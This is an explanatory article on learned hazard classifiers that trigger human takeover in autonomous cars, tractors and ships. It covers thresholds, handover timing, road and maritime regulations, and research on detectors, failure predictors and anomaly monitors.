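# Human takeover triggered by learned hazard classifiers in autonomous vehicles and vessels

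## From hazard signal to human control

Human takeover triggered by a learned hazard classifier is a safety arrangement for autonomous cars, trucks, tractors and ships. The machine normally drives or steers itself. A hazard classifier, which is a model trained on examples, runs alongside the driving software and turns sensor data into a score for whether a hazard is present. When the score passes a set level, the machine stops or takes another cautious action and calls a human, who deals with the situation before automatic operation resumes.

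Engineers add a hazard classifier because driving software is better at measuring shapes and distances than at interpreting what it detects. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, point out that a ship's ordinary collision-avoidance system tracks obstacles and steers around them but does not interpret a diver's flag or a boat on fire. However, the classifier can miss a real hazard or stop a vehicle or vessel when the way ahead is clear.

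### The chain in two scenes

A driverless taxi turns into a city street and meets a row of cones across its lane. Its map shows an open road because nobody had announced the roadworks. A small uncrewed vessel enters a harbour where a buoy carries a blue and white flag. This is flag A of the international signal code, which means "I have a diver down. Keep well clear at slow speed" (Transport Canada, *Buoys and Markers*, 2003). Western Australia's Department of Transport requires vessels to stay at least 50 metres away or, if they cannot, to pass at the slowest safe speed with a lookout for people in the water. Software that uses only geometry would treat the buoy as a small obstacle and might pass five metres from it.

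In both scenes the process begins with cameras, often alongside radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Perception software combines their output into a "world model", a continuously updated picture of the free space, the obstacles and the other traffic. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, stress that the decision-making software has nothing else to check this picture against. If an object is missing from the picture, even flawless decision-making software can steer into it. A hazard classifier provides a second assessment of the scene, but if it uses the same camera images, glare can affect it too.

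Some classifiers detect specific objects, such as cones. An anomaly monitor flags scenes unlike those the system has encountered before, without identifying the hazard. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can describe what a flag on a buoy implies. Christensen and colleagues use a fast anomaly monitor to raise the alert and a slower VLM to determine how to respond.

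The system then compares the score with a threshold and treats a hazard as present if the score is above it. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93% probability that a hazard is present. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data, which are the inputs a hazard classifier is meant to detect.

Once the score exceeds the threshold, the machine begins a fallback manoeuvre, the cautious action it takes on its own before a human takes control. The taxi brakes and stops short of the cones. The vessel can hold its position with its thrusters (station-keeping) or move slowly away from the flag. In the system that Christensen and colleagues built, software draws up to 15 short numbered paths over open water in the camera image, and the VLM picks either one of them or station-keeping. If it picks a path, the vessel follows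 it at one knot, about half a metre per second.

The system sends a takeover request, an alert for a human to take control. The handover window is the time between the hazard signal and effective human control. Control is not yet effective if the person has a hand on the joystick but doesn't know what the alert was about. On vessels, a takeover can last from about twenty seconds to several minutes, according to studies cited by Christensen and colleagues.

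Christensen and colleagues ran the harbour scene five times with a real vessel and human operators in a control room ashore. In the run they describe in detail, the VLM recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, left of the buoy. The operator then took over by joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. The model needed about 30 seconds to answer. The team raised the alert by hand each time, so the runs are evidence that the steps after the alert work together on the water, but they didn't test whether a classifier would detect the flag.

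The last step is the return to automatic operation. A remote operator can send the taxi a route around the cones, which it drives before continuing the trip with almost no interruption. After a manual takeover, someone has to judge whether the machine has passed the hazard. If they hand back control too early, the cones trigger the alert again.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

At any moment a hazard is present or absent, and the system signals or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes.

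| | System signals a hazard | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Hit | Missed detection |
| **No hazard** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A signal that comes too late to help counts as a missed detection. If the taxi gets its alert two metres before the cones, it hits them even though the classifier detected them. The classifier is correctly silent for nearly all of a normal trip, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

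The choice of threshold trades missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose a classifier scores three real lane closures at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the last one in heavy rain. It also scores three harmless scenes, giving 0.6 to cones stacked on a parked lorry, 0.35 to an orange awning and 0.1 to an empty street. With the threshold at 0.5, the system misses the closure in the rain and raises a false alarm at the lorry. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all three closures but adds a false alarm for the awning. Raising it to 0.8 removes both false alarms but misses two of the three closures.

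No threshold sorts these six scenes correctly, because the closure in the rain scores below the cones on the lorry. Lowering the threshold can only add signals, and where the scores of real hazards and harmless scenes overlap, it adds both correct signals and false alarms. To reduce both missed detections and false alarms, engineers need a classifier that separates the scenes better, or more information, such as a second look from closer up. Waiting for that look delays the signal. A high threshold also tends to delay it, because cones usually become easier to recognise as the taxi approaches, and a signal that comes too late counts as a missed detection.

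A false alarm is an error in the hazard signal, and a false halt is a stop or hard slowing in traffic caused by that error. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for road vehicles, gives an example. A driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If a second check had cleared the bag before the vehicle braked, the false alarm would not have caused a false halt. False halts cause delays and can also be dangerous, since, as Molloy and McDermid observe, a car that brakes for an obstacle that does not exist can cause a rear-end collision.

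The definition excludes some needless stops. If the taxi stops for real cones when it could easily have changed lanes, the classifier was right but the response was too cautious, so a better classifier would not prevent the stop.

### Who answers the call

On the road, who must respond depends largely on the level of driving automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises the whole time and should already be watching when a hazard appears. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its design conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system issues a "request to intervene", SAE International's term for a takeover request. That person need not watch the road, and SAE International compares the role to that of someone who hears a fire alarm without having monitored it. The system keeps driving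 for at least several seconds after the request.

A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, without human help. It may stop in its lane or move to the hard shoulder. Level 5 differs in that the system is not restricted to a set of design conditions. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over on their own when a shoulder is free, but they cannot guarantee it, so the person in the seat remains responsible when they can't. If the taxi at the cones is a Level 4 vehicle, it needs a human to get it moving again, but its safety should not depend on how quickly that human responds.

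The human who gets the machine moving may be far away, working as a remote operator or a remote assistant. A remote operator, whom SAE International calls a remote driver, steers or commands the machine directly. A remote assistant answers queries from the machine or suggests a path while it keeps driving itself, as in the examples of the roadworks and the bag. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the robotaxi company's remote staff as assistants who respond to requests from the car, do not monitor it continuously and give advice that its software can reject. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, made the same distinction between assistance and control in its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

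At some companies, the two roles overlap. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's remote assistants can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. In the news article *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Interaksyon reports that some Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training.

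In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety specialist Koopman argues that an assistant who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has performed part of the driving, whatever the job title. A case in the report from Markey's office supports this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which it was free to reject, and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Safety analyses of such systems should probably treat the assistant's answer as an input that can move the vehicle.

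The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* distinguishes whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board, rather than using levels of automation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, invited governments to apply this non-mandatory code for cargo ships from 1 July 2026. Under the code, the human who takes over may be a crew member on board or a remote operator in a control centre. Those responsible should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions, and every ship keeps a human master. IMO defines no separate role of remote assistant. It also has no counterpart to the Level 4 passenger, who can sleep through the alert, because someone on the ship or ashore stays on call.

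### Hazards, faults and the edge of the design conditions

A vehicle or vessel may request human help because of faults in its own equipment as well as external hazards such as cones or divers. IMO defines hazards as situations that can threaten life, health, property or the environment, and a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. Cones across the lane are a hazard even to a taxi with no faults. A camera can fail on an empty road, and self-diagnosis can often detect that fault without a learned model of the scene.

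A third trigger is leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated function is designed to work, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Whether the roadworks fall outside the ODD depends on the vehicle. SAE International describes a taxi-like vehicle that meets unannounced construction within its ODD, and elsewhere a motorway system whose ODD excludes roads under construction. The construction is a hazard that the first vehicle can resolve with help, but it also puts the motorway system outside its ODD. A brief lapse in conditions need not count as an exit. In one SAE International example, a car uses other means to get through a short stretch of faded lane markings, and requests a driver only when a later stretch goes on too long.

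The categories are less distinct at sea because IMO's definition of the ODD covers internal events such as component failures as well as outside conditions. A failed camera can therefore take a function out of its ODD. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes everything it can and cannot do. If one function has left its ODD but the ship is still within its envelope, IMO calls this a degraded state, and the voyage may continue. The whole ship enters a fallback state only when it cannot stay within the envelope. Designers must define this state in advance, along with the procedure for recovering from it. The fallback manoeuvre is one movement the ship may make while in this state.

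### Why stopping means less on water

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 28 metres every second. With hard braking on a dry road, it stops within about 55 metres and then stays in place, though it may obstruct the traffic behind it. A large ship with its engines at full astern may need up to 15 ship lengths to stop, or three kilometres for a 200-metre ship.

Speed also limits how much processing time the chain can use, so a model that is fast enough for a slow harbour craft can be too slow for a car on a motorway. During the 30 seconds that the VLM took in the harbour runs, a vessel at one knot would move about 15 metres, a ship at 15 knots about 230 metres, and the car more than 800 metres.

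A vessel that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current. To stay in one place, it needs working thrusters and reliable position data, and the thrusters can endanger any divers underneath. Christensen and colleagues warn that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible at sea and can add to the risk. They therefore designed their system so that it can either hold its position or move to another location.

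## Deciding what must trigger a handover

Before engineers can build a hazard classifier, someone must decide what it should look for. These decisions are recorded in a trigger list, where each entry describes a situation in which the machine must call a human, what the machine does in the meantime, and how much time it has. To draw up the list, designers write down the operational design domain (ODD), list the hazards that can occur within it or at its edge, mark the ones the machine may not resolve alone, and work out a time budget for each.

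### From operating conditions to triggers

The ODD has to consist of conditions that the machine can check, such as a visibility limit of two nautical miles, which software can compare with a sensor reading, rather than "good visibility". For ships, IMO suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, currents, communications coverage and traffic. Its example of a traffic limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles, which the designer fills in. An ODD for the taxi might list the streets it serves, a top speed, the heaviest rain it may drive in, and whether it may drive through roadworks.

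Instruments can check many of these limits, but no ordinary ship's instrument detects a diver in the water. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, so a designer who excludes diving areas from the harbour vessel's ODD has to give the vessel a way to recognise them. A port notice is enough if someone has announced the dive. Otherwise, the vessel has only its sensors and a hazard classifier. Including diving areas in the ODD would change who deals with the situation after detection, but the vessel would still have to recognise the flag to keep its distance.

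Designers next list the hazards. IMO asks for a risk assessment that covers loss of function, cyber incidents, software failure and fire, along with foreseeable events that can impair several systems at once, such as glare in a shared camera. The list will still be incomplete, so designers can add an entry for unfamiliar scenes and leave their detection to an anomaly monitor. They can't calculate a precise time budget for an unidentified hazard, so they have to assume a bad case, such as a solid obstacle that the monitor notices late.

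Someone then has to decide which hazards need a human. The taxi can use simple geometry to steer around the cones, but its path may lead into the oncoming lane, or a road worker may be directing traffic by hand. If the developer has no good evidence that the software can handle those cases, they should trigger a handover. IMO sets a clearer boundary for vessels. The navigation system may follow the voyage plan within predefined limits of deviation, but any change to the plan needs the master's approval, and the system should alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan. A vessel that can pass the dive buoy at 50 metres without leaving its permitted corridor could do so by itself, but if the channel is too narrow for that, the master has to decide.

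Every hazard added to the trigger list adds false alarms. If ten triggers each produce one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and the alarms seldom coincide, the machine calls a human unnecessarily about once every 100 hours. But if designers leave a hazard off the list, nobody trains the classifier to recognise it, and lowering the threshold may not make up for that.

A short list for the taxi and the vessel might look like this:

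| Trigger | Detected by | Why a human is needed | Machine's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones across the lane | Hazard classifier | The way round may use the oncoming lane | Brake and stop short |
| Flag A on a buoy | Hazard classifier | The channel may be too narrow to keep 50 metres away | Slow down, then hold position or move off |
| Unfamiliar scene | Anomaly monitor | Nobody has tested the machine's response | Slow down |
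| Visibility falling towards its limit | Visibility sensor | The function is about to leave its ODD | Alert early and slow down |
| Camera failure | Self-diagnosis | The remaining sensors may not be enough | Continue on other sensors or stop |
| Loss of the link to shore | Communications monitor | Nobody ashore can see or steer the vessel | Enter a fallback state |

Only the first three rows need a learned model. In the last row, the takeover request cannot reach anyone ashore, so the designer has to choose a state that the vessel can maintain until the link returns. Under the MASS Code, the record attached to a ship's safety certificate contains a similar table, which lists the conditions for entering each fallback state and the predefined response.

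### What the ship code asks for

IMO's non-mandatory MASS Code distinguishes a degraded state from a fallback state, so a ship's trigger list needs two levels of trigger. If fog disables a camera-based lookout but radar and a crew member on the bridge can do its work, an alert is enough. If nothing can replace the lookout, the ship may have to enter a fallback state. A ship that is outside its envelope but has not reached a fallback state is in what IMO calls an "unsafe state", and a missed detection can put it there without anyone noticing.

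Where possible, alerts should come before a system reaches its limit. The navigation system should continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. IMO's examples include alerts that a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD, that the ship needs to enter a fallback state, and that it cannot do so. The ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators while it is entering a fallback state and while it remains there. If the ship deviates beyond its fallback state, contingency plans apply.

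Designers should be able to test the fallback response. A fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and some ships may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. These provisions also offer some protection against false halts. A vessel that stops because its classifier misclassified a blue and white towel as flag A faces the same traffic as one that stops for a real diver, so the fallback state has to be tolerably safe in both cases.

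IMO asks that the human have "ample time and sufficient information" to become aware of the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control, but it does not specify how many seconds that requires. The crew and remote operators should also be able to override the system. The override for navigation should be simple and independent of the system, and should give them control immediately. A joystick that takes control at the first touch would meet that provision, but the operator still needs time to understand the alert. That time has to come from an earlier signal or from a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the vessel out of danger.

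IMO also discourages unnecessary alerts. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and the alert system should be able to limit the total number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Under the chapter on fire, a fire in a single compartment with no direct link to the control of the ship should not lead to a fallback state. Designers could do the same for other triggers by listing, next to each condition that starts a fallback manoeuvre, the similar conditions that must not start one.

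These provisions may become binding in the 2030s. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. At the committee's next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, a working group is to plan how governments will gather experience with the code, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, that session has not yet taken place.

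### What the road rules ask for

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a vehicle in its lane while the driver does something else. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to *UN R157* (2021), an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations.

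The regulation's introduction, which the car-industry information service MarkLines reproduces, makes the system responsible for all situations, including failures, while it is active. The system must hand over safely and be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond appropriately. When it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request, it must also suspend whatever else the driver was doing on the car's displays. Designers therefore have to plan for a driver's failure to respond as a separate trigger, alongside hazards such as cones and fog.

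GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises further changes that the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026, which were then under review. They would clarify that the active system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority.

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle rules, approved broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the two instruments, draft UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object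 within six months, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

The other instrument, a Global Technical Regulation, is for parties to a separate agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party then begins its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or gives written notice that it cannot. The World Forum's approval did not by itself change what American manufacturers must do.

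Both draft instruments rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in the UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A manufacturer would probably have to justify its list of triggers in the safety case and explain why it left any hazards out.

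The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE International proposal for when a vehicle leaves its ODD. The system would have to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person to take over. According to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), China, the European Union, the United States and four other parties sought permission in November 2026 to start amending both instruments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

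China has issued its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles but not automated parking. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and, at Level 3, must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

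If a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can switch the automation back on only after restarting the powertrain. This makes false alarms more disruptive, since an inattentive driver who ignores one will be left stopped at the roadside and have to restart the car.

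Local rules can add to this. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai has required a minimal risk response from driverless test and demonstration vehicles since 30 October 2026, and their operators must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes.

None of the provisions described here, on land or at sea, sets a maximum rate of missed detections or false halts. China's benchmark could cover both, since a competent driver seldom brakes hard for an empty bag, but it does not translate directly into a rate. The existing figures concern other things. Shanghai's 15-minute limit applies to how long a stranded vehicle waits for staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, which summarises a draft amendment to the global regulation, mentions a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, but this measures how hard a vehicle brakes and does not limit how often it may brake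 for nothing. Developers therefore have to set and defend their own limits on both errors, and to do that they first need to know when a signal comes too late.

### How much time a trigger leaves

Suppose the machine continues at full speed until a human has control, and the human then brakes to a stop. The hazard signal must come at this distance or farther from the obstacle:

distance = speed × handover window + stopping distance

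With constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 300 metres during a 10-second handover. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 113 metres, so the signal must come 413 metres before the obstacle. If the car instead brakes by itself immediately after the signal, it stops within 113 metres and 7.5 seconds, before the human would have had control.

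The table applies the formula to other machines. The handover windows are assumed, and real ones vary widely. The car and the taxi brake at 4 m/s² and the tractor at 2 m/s². The ship's stopping distance is the upper figure of 15 ship lengths.

| Machine and speed | Handover window | Travelled during handover | Stopping distance | Signal needed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 108 km/h | 10 seconds | 300 m | 113 m | 413 m |
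| Taxi, 50 km/h | 10 seconds | 139 m | 24 m | 163 m |
| Tractor, 10 km/h | 10 seconds | 28 m | 2 m | 30 m |
| 200-metre ship, 15 knots | 5 minutes | 2.3 km | up to 3 km | up to 5.3 km |

Designers can also reverse the calculation to find how long the machine can wait for a human. They subtract the stopping distance from the distance at which the signal comes, and divide the result by the speed. If the classifier recognises the cones at 80 metres, the taxi has about four seconds. A remote operator who needs ten will be too late, so the taxi has to brake by itself. The car on the motorway has less than three seconds if its signal comes at 200 metres. At that distance, it could wait ten seconds only if it were travelling below about 60 km/h.

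The tractor stops within two metres, so it could often wait safely. Waiting would have little benefit, though, because the tractor is unlikely to have traffic behind it in a field.

The same arithmetic shows when a signal is late enough to count as a missed detection. If the motorway car gets its signal 100 metres before an obstacle and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. Harder braking could prevent the collision but would increase the risk of being hit from behind. A requirement for the classifier should therefore state a distance, and the speed and braking for which that distance is sufficient.

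The formula starts at the signal, so the designer has to add the time the classifier needs to produce the signal and the time for any second check before the machine reacts. At 30 metres per second, each additional second adds 30 metres to the distance the car needs to stop, whether the car or the human brakes. If the hazard is moving towards the machine, the designer has to count its speed too. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close 4.6 kilometres in five minutes.

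Triggers that the machine can foresee allow more time for a handover. A chart can show where communications coverage ends, and a map can show the boundary of the taxi's service area. A ship travelling at 15 knots gives its operator five minutes' notice if it sends an alert 2.3 kilometres before coverage ends, and it can hold its speed in the meantime. It needs to send the alert earlier still to leave room for the fallback manoeuvre in case nobody answers. A camera would struggle to make out a flag on a buoy from several kilometres away, so that trigger can't give the same notice.

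For sudden hazards like the flag, the machine usually has to act before the human is ready, though it does not have to stop completely. At five knots, a small vessel covers about 770 metres during a five-minute handover. If it slows to one knot at the signal, it covers about 150 metres in the same time. Christensen and colleagues' vessel followed its chosen path at that speed.

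## Building the hazard classifier

Some entries on a trigger list are much easier to train for than others. A developer can photograph thousands of cones but can't collect unfamiliar scenes in the same way, because a scene stops being unfamiliar once it is in the training data. Hazard classifiers therefore follow four main designs, which differ mostly in what they learn from.

| Design | Learns from | Meaning of a positive result | Typically misses |
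|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for named hazards | Labelled images of each hazard | This type of object is present | Hazards that are not on its list |
| Failure predictor | Records of perception errors or collisions | The driving software is likely to fail | Failures unlike those in the records |
| Anomaly monitor | Normal scenes | Nothing similar is in the record | Dangerous scenes that resemble normal ones |
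| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images and text, largely from the internet | The scene is dangerous, for a stated reason | Small or distant cues |

A system can combine several of these designs.

### Detectors for named hazards

The most direct design is an object detector. Engineers draw boxes around the cones in many camera images, label them, and train the model until its boxes and labels match theirs. On the road, the model outputs a list of boxes for each image, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The hazard score can be the highest score for any cone in the taxi's lane.

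These detectors can process live video, but they only recognise the classes they were trained on. Christensen and colleagues note that the usual detectors for ships learn from image datasets with few classes, which leave out rare hazards such as diver's flags and fires. A detector trained on boats and buoys would probably label the dive buoy correctly but miss the flag. To add the flag, engineers would need images of it at many distances, in different light, and hanging limp. They would have to collect a similar set of images for each additional hazard.

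An open-vocabulary detector reduces the work of building a classifier because engineers can add a class by typing its name. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) used one called OWL-ViT, which took 25 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer. Engineers still have to think of the name, and the detector can make mistakes on unusual images. In a driving simulator, it sometimes labelled ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs".

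A detector can also identify an object correctly when the object doesn't have its usual meaning. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from Tesla cars. Some braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards, and in other cases the automation disengaged because a truck was carrying traffic lights that were switched off. No single component had failed in either case.

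Running two detectors on different sensors can expose some of these errors. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) put a box with a poster of a car on it in front of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera detector labelled the poster as a truck, while the lidar detector found no vehicle. When the box entered a safety zone calculated from the car's speed and steering angle, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. A check like this needs no examples of the hazard, but it can't catch anything both detectors miss.

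### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

Treating a low detector score as the hazard signal fails in several ways, although it requires no second model.

Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among the classes in their training data, and there may be no option for "none of these". If the classes are boats, buoys and piers, a classifier shown a floating container still divides the score among those three, and it may give "pier" 0.9. That score only measures how well the container fits "pier" compared with the other classes. If the detector misses the container completely, it draws no box, so there is no low score to notice.

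Changes in weather and light make confidence scores even less reliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) points out that such changes can lead to wrong predictions with high confidence and correct predictions with low confidence. A monitor that relied on confidence would miss hazards in the first case and raise false alarms in the second.

An accurate confidence score may not measure the relevant hazard. Sinha and colleagues describe an air taxi that has located its landing pad and assigns high confidence to landing there, although the building underneath is on fire. Similarly, a score of 0.99 for "buoy" is justified for the buoy with the diver's flag, but it gives no information about the diver.

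### Predicting an error or a collision

Another option is to train a second model on the first model's mistakes. Salvi and colleagues ran a standard object detector on about 8,750 road images and recorded where it missed an object. Their monitor predicts whether the detector will miss something, using eight facts about the image rather than the image itself. These include the weather, road type, time of day, brightness and whether the image is blurred.

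The monitor uses fuzzy rules, in which a case can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. Training produced ten groups of conditions, each with a typical example. The degree to which a new image belongs to a group is:

membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

The distance is how far the new conditions are from the group's typical example, and the spread is how much conditions vary within the group. Membership is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 at a distance of one spread, and 0.1 at three spreads. Two of the ten groups, dark city streets on clear nights and city streets under overcast daytime skies, predicted missed objects.

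People can read these rules, which helps when writing an ODD. Salvi and colleagues drafted an ODD that excluded both groups, then tested the monitor on images still inside it, where the monitor helped very little. The detector missed objects in about 41% of these images. The monitor flagged 3.2% of all images and caught about 4% of those with missed objects, while flagging the same share at random would have caught about 3%. Roughly 0.5% of images contained a dangerous miss, such as an undetected stopped car ahead, and the monitor caught none of them. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

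Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without making the detector much less available. Their results support the claim about availability, since false alarms were rare. The safety gain was small, which they attribute to the operational design domain (ODD) already excluding the worst conditions. But the detector still missed objects in two out of five images, so the monitor had many misses left to catch. Weather and image quality probably don't predict well enough whether one particular car is hard to detect.

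Other monitors predict a collision instead of a perception error. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents one for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Its inputs are the obstacles Apollo has detected, the paths Apollo predicts for them, the path Apollo plans for the car, and Apollo's steering, throttle and brake commands. The monitor combines the last ten frames of these signals into a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds.

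Training such a model requires many crashes, so Cheng and colleagues generated them in a simulator, using one set of scenarios with vehicles cutting in on a motorway and another at an intersection without a protected turn. They labelled each frame as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds. The training data contained 33 collisions on the motorway and 110 at the intersection. The model is small, with about 35,000 parameters, and takes 6.26 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor.

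Cheng and colleagues compared it with two established rules, time-to-collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and with SelfOracle, a learned monitor that uses only camera images. Time-to-collision divides the gap to another vehicle by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives four seconds. RSS uses formulas for the minimum safe distance ahead and to the side. To make the comparison fair, they calibrated every method to the same target false-alarm rate on safe driving. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that each method caught.

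| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| Cheng and colleagues' monitor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

The learned monitor did best in every column. Just before a vehicle cuts in, a crash is hard to predict with a rule based on gaps and speeds, because the vehicle's position and speed can be much the same whether or not a crash follows. The learned monitor's lead is least certain on the motorway at a 1% false alarm rate, where results varied considerably between three training runs and the best monitor missed more than four out of five dangerous frames.

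When the monitor correctly predicted a collision at the 5% setting, it gave an average of 2.3 seconds' warning on the motorway and 2.5 seconds at the intersection, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 seconds for time-to-collision. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers about 70 metres in 2.3 seconds but needs 113 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Cheng and colleagues took their three-second limit from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they acknowledge that it may not leave enough time to intervene. A monitor like this can trigger automatic braking but gives too little warning to hand control to a human.

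The monitor's performance also depends on which failures its training data includes. Cheng and colleagues searched the simulator for scenarios in which the monitor's predictions were furthest from the outcome, then retrained the monitor on those scenarios. In crashes that the first version had missed, the share of dangerous frames caught at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 2% to 14% on the motorway and from 6% to 12% at the intersection, so most still went undetected. All these results come from simulations of two kinds of traffic situation, so the monitor's performance on real roads is unknown.

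A collision predictor has a more basic limitation in the case of the vessel near the diver's flag, because its inputs give no sign of a collision if the perception software doesn't record that a person may be underwater.

### Anomaly monitors

Engineers build an anomaly monitor from a record of normal operation and a measure of how much a new scene differs from that record, so they don't need examples of hazards.

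An autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, can measure the difference. After training on ordinary scenes, it reconstructs similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can be the score, as it is in SelfOracle. Aslam and colleagues used autoencoders and a related method in their car, and tested the monitor with a person lying on the ground in a car park. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down. The monitor flagged the scene, and the car made an emergency stop and saved the data.

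Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model with the recorded scene and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person, and the anomaly monitor raised no flag and triggered no emergency stop. They fairly describe this as the system learning from experience, but the person was still lying in the car's path. An anomaly monitor measures familiarity, and a familiar scene can be just as dangerous as a new one. Before developers add a hazardous scene to the normal record, they should check that another part of the system will respond to it. The trial was a demonstration, with no measured error rates.

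The opposite error is flagging a harmless scene because it looks new. Sinha and colleagues tested a monitor that used CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings. In simulated driving, the monitor caught 86% of hazards and flagged 5% of normal frames when its record included the routes used in the test. When they removed those routes, it flagged 57% of normal frames.

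One remedy is to convert the image into words first. A description such as "a street with parked cars and a cyclist" leaves out the colour of the buildings and the angle of the sun, so two streets that look different can have nearly the same description. Sinha and colleagues found that differences in visual appearance did not affect the text-based version of their monitor.

### The harbour monitor step by step

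Christensen and colleagues adapted the text version for vessels. They prompt a VLM, GPT-4o, to summarise the camera image in one sentence, focusing on objects and hazards that matter for navigation and leaving out the vessel itself and the people on board. A second model then converts the sentence into an embedding.

The monitor compares this embedding with 1,000 others that the team had made in advance from normal images in a maritime dataset. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

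similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

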